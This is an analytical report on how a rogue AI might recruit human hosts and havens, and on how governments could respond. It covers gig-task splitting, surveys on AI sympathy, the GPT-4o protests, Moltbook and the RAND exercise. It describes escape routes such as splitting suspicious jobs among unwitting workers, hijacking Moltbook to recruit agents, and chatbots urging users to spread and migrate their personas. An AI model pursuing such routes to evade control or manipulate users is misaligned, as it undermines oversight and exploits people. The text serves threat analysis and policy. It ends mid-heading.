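A rogue AI could divide a large job into small tasks that look harmless. One worker might collect a parcel, another photograph a building and a third phone a supplier. None of them would need to sympathize with the AI or even know it existed. The RentAHuman listings show that people can already advertise such tasks cheaply, and the workers see only their own part.

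Unlike the staff of the secret haven described earlier, unwitting workers don't know a secret they could betray. But they will probably tell an investigator everything they remember, because they have no reason to stay silent. An investigator who interviewed a few of them could learn an address, a payment account and a delivery date, and might work out from these what no single worker knew.

Splitting the job helps the AI only if it makes each task much less suspicious. Suppose that one worker given the whole job would have a 50% chance of reporting it. If the AI divides the job among 20 workers who decide independently, each must have less than about a 3.4% chance of reporting their task for the overall chance of a report to fall below 50%. A worker asked to collect a parcel might be that unlikely to report it, but one asked to open a bank account for a stranger probably would not be.

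Paying twenty workers also leaves a trail of twenty payments, which a bank or marketplace can connect even if the workers never meet. Most RentAHuman listings gave prices in dollars, but workers' profiles also included cryptocurrency wallets, so checks by banks might miss some payments.

The marketplace could look for suspicious listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules picked out 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers had classified only one of these as innocent. That result is probably too favourable, because they wrote the rules after classifying the same listings. They also warn that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules. A task that is harmless by itself would pass any rule of this kind.

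Workers who don't know the purpose of a task are also less useful, because they can't notice when the instructions defeat it. Mona's staff could stop her from exploding eggs because they knew they were running a café. A rogue AI that relied on uninformed workers would have to be much better organized than Luna.

Sheltering an AI is hard to split into small tasks because the shelter has to last. A courier's part ends with the delivery, but the person whose name is on a lease remains responsible for the rent and electricity, and for answering any questions from the police. That person may not know at first that they are helping an AI, but the longer the arrangement lasts, the more chances they have to work out what they are hosting. Splitting tasks could therefore help an AI set up a site more than it would help keep the site running.

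### From a conversation to a lasting host

The experiments cover the early steps towards recruiting a host much better than the later ones.

| What the AI would need a person to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Change their mind about an issue | Tested on thousands of people, in text |
| Do something small and lawful | Tested with donations of up to £1 |
| Accept ordinary work and stay for months | Achieved by a few agents, with a company as the legal employer |
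| Do something harmful without knowing it | Attempted against a few real people, without success in the most serious cases |
| Lend their identity for a fee | Advertised, with applicants but no reliable count of completed jobs |
| Knowingly break the law for an AI | Not tested in these studies |
| Keep helping after learning that the AI is rogue | Not tested in these studies |

The criminal hosts described earlier partly fill this gap in the evidence. If an AI could pay MaxiDed's prices, some hosts might not care who the customer was. But an AI that wanted more loyalty than it could get by paying rent would have to persuade them in ways that no study has tested.

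The last steps may be impossible to test directly, because nobody could ethically release a rogue AI to find out who would hide it. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on AI persuasion as "weakly plausible", meaning it suggests a real ability but has serious weaknesses as a guide to real conditions. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to get highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

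Researchers could still get closer to a realistic test without committing a crime. They could have an agent hire people for harmless work and tell them partway through that it was operating without anyone's permission, then record who carried on, who quit and who reported it. The researchers would have to tell the workers the truth afterwards, and some workers might guess that they were in an experiment. But even a few hundred workers would provide a first estimate of how many people would report such an AI for each person willing to keep working for it.

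## Surveys and field reports on people who side with AI systems

A rogue AI would have less persuading to do if some people were already on its side. Some people are attached to a particular model. Others believe that AI systems have moral standing, meaning it can be wrong to harm them. A few would welcome AI as humanity's successor, and others release autonomous agents for profit or amusement. One person can belong to several of these groups, but the groups want different things.

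| Group | Why they might help a rogue AI | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| People attached to a model | It is the model they miss, or imitates it well | They have no interest in any other model |
| People who believe AIs have moral standing | Deletion looks to them like killing | They also care about the people it could harm |
| People who welcome AI succession | It looks like the start of the future they want | They may want a peaceful handover to a better AI |
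| People who release agents | It earns money or entertains them | It becomes expensive, boring or illegal |

### Surveys on AI sentience and rights

The Sentience Institute, a research organization, has surveyed Americans since 2021 about "sentient" AIs, roughly those with experiences of their own. The most recent results from its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey come from 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% believed sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. In a second sample of 1,510 people from the survey website Prolific, who had more experience with AI, 11% believed it. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions a 2025 wave but gives no results.

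The best figures on support for legal rights are older. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AIs and 26.8% supported them for all AIs. It also found that 45.2% thought it wrong to reprogram a sentient AI without its consent, and 35.6% would consider a demonstration. These percentages may overstate support, because in the AIMS tables Pauketat and colleagues count "somewhat agree" as agreement and leave out everyone who had no opinion.

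None of these questions is about shutting down an AI. Someone could object to reprogramming a sentient AI and still want to stop one that was attacking a hospital, or doubt that the attacker was sentient. People can also care about AIs and want to restrain them. In 2024, 66% of the AIMS sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, which a person might favour because such an AI could suffer.

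People who use AI for companionship seem more sympathetic to AI. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of Replika, a companion app, with users of ChatGPT. Replika users rated rights for chatbots 4.76 on average, compared with 3.51 for ChatGPT users. Using Replika may have changed their minds, or people who already felt this way may have chosen it.

Even people who use AI for emotional support disagree about whether it should have rights. In September 2025 the polling company Verasight surveyed 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% favoured rights similar to those of humans, and 34% opposed any rights. The question mentioned obligations as well as protections, so the 38% were not endorsing an AI free to do as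 it liked. About one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults that February.

The views of people who build AI matter disproportionately because some of them can access the weights of a leading model. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that about half of both practitioners and the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness. Only 42% of practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI would ever need protections like human rights. Another 17% rejected it more weakly and 21% were neutral, so up to a fifth may have agreed. An employee who acted on such a belief could do more for a rogue AI than thousands of petitioners, but favouring legal protection is very different from being willing to steal a model.

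### The protests over GPT-4o

The largest known campaign to keep an AI model available concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying customers had wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice and despite protests.

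The size of the movement is hard to judge from the number of posts. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, but only 381 accounts had written them. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but many of these could also have come from the same people. A petition against the final retirement passed 22,000 signatures, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. That is about one for every 8,600 of the 190 million people who used ChatGPT daily in 2025.

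Users also planned street protests for 4, 6 and 11–12 February at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, according to a PiunikaWeb (2026) report published before they took place. Organizers called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" in the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

Some people protested for reasons other than emotional attachment to a chatbot. Lai found signs of such attachment in about 27% of posts and signs of relying on GPT-4o for work in about 13%. One user who ran a creative business described losing a partner without notice. Many objected mainly to having no choice, and posts that described the change as coercion were more likely to mention users' rights.

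*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional sensitivity can lead users to oppose its retirement. No one has shown that GPT-4o did this deliberately, and anger at losing a paid product explains much of the reaction. But a company that hesitates for commercial reasons to withdraw a popular model might also hesitate when the model is dangerous, and a delay of days could matter.

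In August the campaign won GPT-4o six more months on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could still switch it off. Most of the users' requests would have left OpenAI with that control. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, a petition with 1,196 signatures, asked for a "Classic Mode" in ChatGPT. *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to open-source the model, which would have let anyone with the hardware run it and left OpenAI unable to recall it. GPT-4o was not a rogue AI and was far from the most capable model by then, so releasing it would have added little to the risk of an AI takeover. Asking a company to open-source a dangerous model would amount to asking for thousands of potential havens, even if everyone who signed only wanted to keep talking to it.

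### Users who spread AI personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who worked to spread a chatbot's character. Adele Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase in April, usually among users of GPT-4o. A typical user announced that their chatbot had "awakened", posted long manifestos on its behalf and eventually let it write nearly all of their comments.

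Lopez reports that users then began projects, often at the chatbot's urging. They shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it. They founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and tried to get their texts into the training data of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced the kind of persona she had been reading about.

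This evidence has serious gaps. Lopez collected the cases by hand, looking for a striking pattern, and doesn't say how many there were. She names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of ordinary Reddit or ChatGPT users. Because people and chatbots wrote the posts together, readers cannot tell which of them proposed a project. Her successful tests show that a prompt can produce a persona, but not whether the persona has any aim of its own.

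One commenter on the post objected that Lopez had paid too little attention to what the users believed. The commenter argued that if users thought they were helping sentient beings in trouble, their behaviour was misguided altruism and "parasite" was the wrong word. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance. Either motive could help an AI recruit people, but an altruist might stop on learning that the AI was harming people, while someone who enjoyed being chosen might look for reasons not to believe it.

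A spore is text and contains no model weights, so it works only when somebody loads it into a model, and a company can block it on its own models. Still, some users moved their persona to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion. They did this unpaid, using text files. A rogue AI would need someone to do the same kind of work with hardware after a shutdown.

Users' loyalty to the chatbots was often brief. Lopez writes that users usually recovered when the chatbot told too blatant a lie, and that activity fell noticeably in August 2025, probably because GPT-4o was unavailable for a few days.

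### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Lopez also found plans for a successor to present civilization, usually posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. She called them very silly. A chatbot apparently wrote much of the text, so the plans are weak evidence that the people who posted them wanted humanity replaced.

Some people hold the view without a chatbot's influence. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, has argued publicly that humanity should prepare for succession by AI. The surveys above do not measure how many people agree with him. People who believe in an open, gradual handover also have little reason to hide a rogue AI that might discredit the idea. But even a few of them could have a large effect if they worked at an AI company or could afford a data centre.

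### Truth Terminal, OpenClaw and Moltbook

People have already given AI agents money, accounts and always-on computers, mostly out of curiosity or in the hope of profit. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X. The bot later promoted a joke cryptocurrency that someone else had created, and the coin's market value briefly passed $1 billion. An AI with a following can evidently attract money, but Andy Ayrey, who built the bot, supervised it throughout, and human speculators drove up the coin's price.

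OpenClaw is open-source software that keeps an agent running on its user's computer. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes its scheduler, which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a list of tasks. On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for these agents that humans can read but not post on. Within 72 hours, the site claimed 1.5 million agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

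Much of what looked like an independent society of machines on Moltbook had people behind it. Owners write the files that set an agent's character and goals, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), and a human has to verify each agent by email and a post on X. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that every account was an AI. The busiest account in that study posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. A person could hardly keep that up, but a simple script could, without an AI deciding anything. When a Moltbook agent demanded freedom, it might have been following its owner's instructions or imitating science fiction, or a human might have written the post.

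*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined 39,026 posts and found that 18.4% contained language that could prompt another agent to act, such as commands or links. The study used a list of words and phrases to identify these posts, a method that cannot show whether any agent obeyed.

None of this makes OpenClaw agents rogue, since their owners authorized them and can turn them off. The companies that provide Claude, GPT and Gemini can also cut off agents that run on those models. No company could do that to an agent that ran on an openly available model on its owner's machine. An owner who lost interest and forgot about such an agent would become a negligent host.

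Moltbook offers a way to reach many agents at once, because agents that join the site fetch instructions from its server each time they check in and carry them out. Police used a similar weakness to disable the Emotet botnet, but a criminal or a rogue AI that took over Moltbook's server could use this one to recruit agents.

### How many sympathizers would become hosts

The United States has about 260 million adults. If 17% of them believe that sentient AIs exist, that is about 44 million people. Running 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, at 18 tasks per server, would take 556 servers. If each host kept one server, about one in 80,000 of those believers would be enough to host all the copies.

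Such a calculation makes sympathizers look more dangerous than they are, because it ignores the steps between holding an opinion and running a server. At $300,000 each, the 556 servers would cost about $167 million. Anthis and colleagues note that what people tell a survey often differs from what they do, and hosting a rogue AI takes much more than attending a demonstration.

The 22,000 people who signed the petition for GPT-4o are a better starting point, since they at least did something. The rates that follow are invented. Suppose 1 in 100 signers would shelter a rogue AI even if it were illegal. Of those, suppose 1 in 100 could get a server for a large model, while half could run a small model on a good gaming computer. Suppose also that a host has a 25% chance of lasting a year without giving up or getting caught.

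| | One-terabyte model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| People who signed | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Willing to shelter a rogue AI | 220 | 220 |
| Able to run it | 2.2 | 110 |
| Still running it after a year | 0.55 | 27.5 |
| Chance that at least one host lasts the year | 42% | Almost 100% |

Most of the difference comes from cost. If only 1 in 10,000 people were willing to host, the chance that at least one host lasted the year would fall to about 0.5% for the large model and 24% for the small one. Surveys do not show which rate is closer to the truth. The table also assumes that hosts have the model's weights. GPT-4o's admirers did not have them, so they could not have hosted it.

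Secrecy would be another problem. The GPT-4o protesters organized on X and Reddit and put out a press release, and the people Lopez studied advertised their personas wherever they could. That is a good way to find sympathizers, but investigators can read the same forums and pose as volunteers. Hosts who avoided the forums would be harder to catch, but they would have trouble finding each other or replacing anyone who quit.

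Legal risk would deter some people but barely affect others. Running a model that its developer has released for download is ordinarily legal, so someone with a rogue agent based on such a model might not be breaking any law until the agent did something illegal. A person who hid a stolen model would face prosecution from the start. Making it a crime to shelter a known rogue AI would discourage people who do it for fun, but someone who believed they were saving a life might accept prison to do what they thought was right.

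Sympathizers are therefore much more likely to help small models survive than to help a large one gain power. Even the 27.5 small hosts in the table could not train a strong successor. An ideological supporter who is very rich or works in a data centre could change this, and no average would reveal such a person.

### Opposing deletion without wanting the AI free

People who object to deleting an AI may have good reasons. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a 2024 argument that AI systems may soon become conscious or "robustly agentic", so companies should treat AI welfare as a practical problem now. Even without certainty, there is a case for keeping a model's file if the model might be capable of being harmed, deletion cannot be undone and storage is cheap. This reasoning does not require running the model or setting it free.

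Lopez's rough calculation shows how a small probability can seem to matter a great deal. She assumed that 190 million people each started one ChatGPT conversation a day and that GPT-4o handled 65% of them. Over 128 days, GPT-4o would have handled about 15.8 billion conversations. If each had a 0.01% chance of involving a being with the moral weight of a person, the expected number of such beings would be 1.58 million.

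The result depends almost entirely on counting every conversation as a separate being. If the whole model counts as one being, the same 0.01% probability gives an expected number of 0.0001. The probability is also a guess. But someone who rejects Lopez's number can still think an easy precaution is worthwhile.

Anthropic took one such precaution in late 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of its models and interviewing them before retirement, according to *Save GPT-4o*. Authorities could take a similar approach to a rogue AI by stopping every copy they found and keeping one offline under guard. Sympathizers could support this without having to choose between deletion and escape. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026 when it shut down its research model and locked away the weights. If an AI believed the promise of preservation, it might also have less reason to flee before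 its replacement, which was one of the motives Karnofsky described.

Preserving a model creates a security risk, because an employee or a spy could steal the archived copy. Retiring a model from a product also differs from deleting it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that it would stay available to developers. Wu adds that four days later OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT and left developers with one from November 2024. The withdrawn version might be the one users cared about.

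Saving a model's weights may also fail to preserve what matters morally, which could be a persona that exists only in its instructions and its history with one user. Lopez has begun to archive spores in encrypted form, and hopes to run some of the personas together if she can get funding. She also suggests that companies could give personas some computing time of their own. Both could happen on ordinary servers with the owner's permission, so neither would require sheltering a rogue system.

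An offline archive would not satisfy everyone. People who miss a particular model want to talk to it, so longer notice or paid access on the company's servers would serve them better. Some advocates want more than safekeeping. *Beyond Mimicry* mentions a 2023 proposal by Kiškis to recognize AI freedom on the basis of mutual respect instead of human supremacy. Someone who accepted this proposal could see indefinite storage as imprisonment. They would still need an argument for releasing an AI that was likely to hurt people, since societies that recognize human freedom also detain dangerous humans.

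## Exercises and feasibility studies on acting against a host state

A rogue AI can be kept offline under guard only if whoever holds it agrees to stop it. If a government refuses, other governments have to decide what to threaten and what to do if the threat fails. The closest evidence comes from an exercise in which officials and analysts acted out a crisis, and a study of whether drastic countermeasures could work.

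### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials that makes recommendations to the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 7 were current or former top officials, 10 were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts.

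The committee met after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, other countries had suffered similar attacks, and nobody knew who had done it. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

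At the first meeting, participants wanted to know who was responsible for the attack before choosing a response, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had launched it, they would consider it an act of war and want to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

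Participants also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop an AI when it tries to do harm would also protect against one that a rogue state controls. Such defences would work without the host's cooperation, but they would have to withstand a system that might be more capable than the people who built the defences.

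At the second meeting, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, since it would need to know where the machines were and get help from their manufacturers, some of which were foreign. They also wanted their government and China's to set up a back channel before any crisis.

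The scenario did not include a government that had no part in the attack but refused to stop it. If the AI's main site were in China, Washington would need Beijing's help to lock down networks elsewhere while also pressuring Beijing over the site. The participants had treated these two approaches as alternatives.

Identifying who was responsible could also take longer than in the exercise. In July 2026 OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in a week after it ended, about as long as the participants waited for their answer. But OpenAI had records of its own agents, and investigators would have no such records for an AI in another country's guarded data centre.

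The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do, because two-thirds of the participants were analysts and Smith and colleagues do not list each group's final recommendations.

### Three options with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialized AI. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, assumed the rogue AI had spread or soon would spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He therefore left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would often suit a known haven better.

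A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may have similar protection. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can be sure how much equipment would fail.

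Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even a pulse aimed at one data centre would affect an area about the size of South Korea. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more reliably than the AI's chips, and people would lose computers and communications they needed to fight whatever survived.

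A host state could not prevent the pulse by refusing consent, but a nuclear-armed one might mistake the pulse for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer notes that even nuclear-armed partner countries might retaliate.

**Global internet shutdown.** Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of the companies that run these networks are probably outside the United States, and smaller networks might still provide other routes.

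The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the operators shut their servers down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. However, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

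Physically disconnecting networks would be more thorough, but the internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some data, and a host state that refused to take part could keep its domestic network running. Banks, emergency services and the people hunting the AI would also lose their connections. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could at best contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it.

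Vermeer discusses two kinds of specialized AI that could pursue a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves into computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Operators could run the hunter/killer AI on entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

That advantage would disappear if a state gave the rogue AI a data centre. The host could also keep important machines off the network, where the hunter could not reach them. Releasing either program inside the host's territory would be a cyberattack, and vermin would slow down hospitals and businesses as readily as they slowed down the AI. A hunter with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might escape its operators' control and become a second rogue AI.

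Vermeer thinks specialized AI is more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, though still highly speculative. He suggests using specialized AI first, then an internet shutdown to stop surviving copies from spreading, and a pulse only as a last resort. The specialized AI has to come before the shutdown because it needs a working network to reach its targets.

His study is an exploratory assessment and tests none of the three. Its pessimistic conclusions apply mainly to an AI that is already everywhere. A single haven is an easier target, unless copies would survive in many other countries.

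### From private evidence to force

Against a known host, governments could start with mild pressure and increase it. They could also take several steps at once.

An envoy could privately show the host's leaders what their data centre was running. The evidence would have to protect secret sources and be something the host's engineers could check for themselves, such as a list of accounts or a pattern of traffic. Delivering it in person would be safer, because an AI in the ministry's network could read or change a message. Participants in one run of the RAND exercise worried that the AI might have compromised ordinary communications.

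An offer would have to give the host something it valued more than the AI. Because nobody can prove that the AI has been deleted, regular payments would be safer than a lump sum. A host that earned $2 billion a year from its AI might accept $2.5 billion a year for as long as inspectors saw no unexplained use of its chips. If inspectors caught the host cheating after one year, it would lose the remaining payments. But generous terms might tempt another government to shelter an AI in order to be paid for giving it up.

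Sanctions need the cooperation of the host's main trading partners and may take years to hurt. A government already under sanctions, such as North Korea's, has less to lose from new ones.

The United States has the most influence over a host state's chip supply because it designs most of the leading chips. Its November 2026 rule against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Similar controls could stop a host from expanding its computing capacity, though its existing chips might run for years.

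Chip controls can also make cooperation harder to get. The United States announced the rule three days before President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and China threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

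Cable owners, satellite companies and neighbouring countries could isolate the host state by cutting its international network links. They would not need its consent, because every international cable has an end outside its territory. However, a single neighbour that refused could keep the host connected. Isolation would also cut off the host's ordinary citizens, and it could not stop someone from carrying the AI's weights across a border on a small drive.

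Sabotaging a haven would require access through the site's network, suppliers or staff. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. Saboteurs at a haven would also have to get past an AI that could watch its own network at all hours.

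An attacker using force would need to know the site's location, have weapons that could reach it and be willing to face retaliation. Bombs can destroy chips and power supplies. Soldiers might also capture drives and records that lead to other copies of the AI, but sending soldiers in would be much riskier than bombing.

| Step | Nuclear-armed host | Weak host | Deceived host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | May help if leaders fear losing control of the AI | Needs to come with practical help | May be enough |
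| Offers | Security guarantees may matter more than money | Engineers, equipment or troops | Replacements for services the AI provides |
| Sanctions | Slow, and the host can retaliate | Do not give the host the ability to act | Could turn a possible partner into an opponent |
| Chip denial | Limits growth, unless the host makes its own chips | Limits large models more than small ones | Unnecessary if the host cooperates |
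| Network isolation | The host may treat it as an attack | Possible, perhaps with consent | Possible, perhaps with consent |
| Sabotage | Deniable, but could escalate | Outsiders may be able to act openly with permission | Hard to justify before showing the host evidence |
| Force | Could lead to nuclear war | Possible, perhaps as a joint operation | A last resort if officials refuse to believe the evidence |

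Analysts could easily mistake a deceived host for a willing one. Suppose one in five suspected governments knows what it is sheltering, and analysts judge each government correctly 90% of the time. Of 100 suspected governments, they would correctly identify 18 of the 20 willing hosts but also accuse eight of the 80 that knew nothing. Nearly a third of their accusations would be wrong. Showing a government the evidence first is therefore useful even when analysts feel sure, because its response is further evidence.

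Slow pressure gives the AI more time to spread. If the chance of a copy reaching another host is 2% each month, it is about 22% over a year. An immediate raid might still be riskier if it had a 30% chance of causing the operators to scatter copies. With these invented figures, up to about 17 months of pressure would carry less risk of spread than the raid, provided the pressure worked in the end. A higher monthly risk would greatly weaken the case for patience.

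### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way for states to restrain each other's AI projects. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or its builders to lose control of it.

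The threatened measures escalate from spying and quiet interference with a rival's training runs to cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally to bombing data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that the major powers could already do much of this. To make the arrangement more stable, it suggested that states build data centres away from cities and tell each other how they would escalate.

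The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. It therefore depends on saboteurs seeing the danger in time and being able to stop it.

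Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued that a state might not know how close its rival was to a breakthrough, and that sabotage might delay a project without ending it. They also thought it unclear what a state would have to do to provoke an attack, whereas a nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. In a RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that strikes on another major power's data centres could start a wider war.

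Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, defended the proposal by arguing that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines and that spies have many ways to learn about a large AI project. They also argued that a threat can discourage a project without being certain to stop it. These replies address the uncertainty of the threat better than the risk of war. A 50% chance of losing a data centre might deter a leader, but a country that carried out such a threat against a nuclear power would still face that power's response.

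The proposal is best suited to a host that controls its AI reasonably well, because leaders there can weigh the threat and order a shutdown. It is less suited to a host that has lost control, because the leaders might want to comply but be unable to, and the AI might respond to the threat by sending copies elsewhere.

MAIM also differs in that it mainly concerns projects still training a model. Sabotage during training can destroy months of work, especially if it also corrupts the saved versions. A rogue AI already has its weights, so a host can restart it on other chips soon after an attack. Saboteurs would have to find and disable each new site to keep the AI off.

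They would have a better chance of stopping the AI from training a stronger successor, because training one would require a large cluster. Sabotage might therefore keep a protected AI from gaining power even if the AI survived. It does not require anyone in the host country to obey the threat.

### The law on hosts and helpers

A state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states goes back at least to 1949, when the International Court of Justice applied it in the *Corfu Channel* case. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors in 1946. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

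The court did not need to establish who had laid the mines. By the same reasoning, a host might be responsible for failing to stop an AI that it neither built nor controlled. A deceived host would have a defence until somebody told it the truth, so a formal warning would have legal as well as practical value. But governments disagree about whether this duty fully applies to harm done through computer networks, and the United Nations has endorsed it in that context only as a voluntary norm.

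The same judgment limits what a victim can lawfully do on its own. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the court ruled that this had violated Albanian sovereignty. An unauthorized operation to delete a rogue AI from a foreign data centre might be unlawful for a similar reason, even if the host had broken the law first.

The UN Charter generally allows force without the host's consent only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authorization of the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each have a veto. The United States has claimed a right to act in self-defence where a government is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory, as it did when it struck Islamic State in Syria in 2014. That description closely matches the definition of a haven, but many governments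 do not accept the doctrine. A state would have a much better claim to self-defence against an AI that killed people by attacking a power grid than against one that stole money or copied itself.

Extradition applies to people, so a government could request the technician who maintained the AI's servers but not the AI itself. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Most extradition treaties require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which could protect someone who worked on the system with the host's approval.

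The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would make it easier for willing governments to cooperate. It requires members to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers, and to punish accomplices. Members must also help each other preserve and obtain electronic evidence, and keep a contact point available at all hours. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It would do little against a determined host, because a state may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and the convention gives foreign police no right to enter its territory.

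No country appears to have a specific crime of knowingly helping a rogue AI. Prosecutors would have to rely on other offences, such as computer misuse, money laundering, theft of trade secrets or breach of sanctions. Charging someone as an accomplice might be difficult because an accomplice normally helps another person commit a crime, and an AI is not a legal person.

American federal law can treat someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. That could cover a person who sent an agent to steal money, but it would be harder to use against someone who only gave an existing agent electricity and a place to run. A specific offence could close this gap, though it would have to distinguish people who shelter a known rogue AI from researchers who study one in secure conditions. A host state could still exempt its own staff.

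### The US–China incident channel

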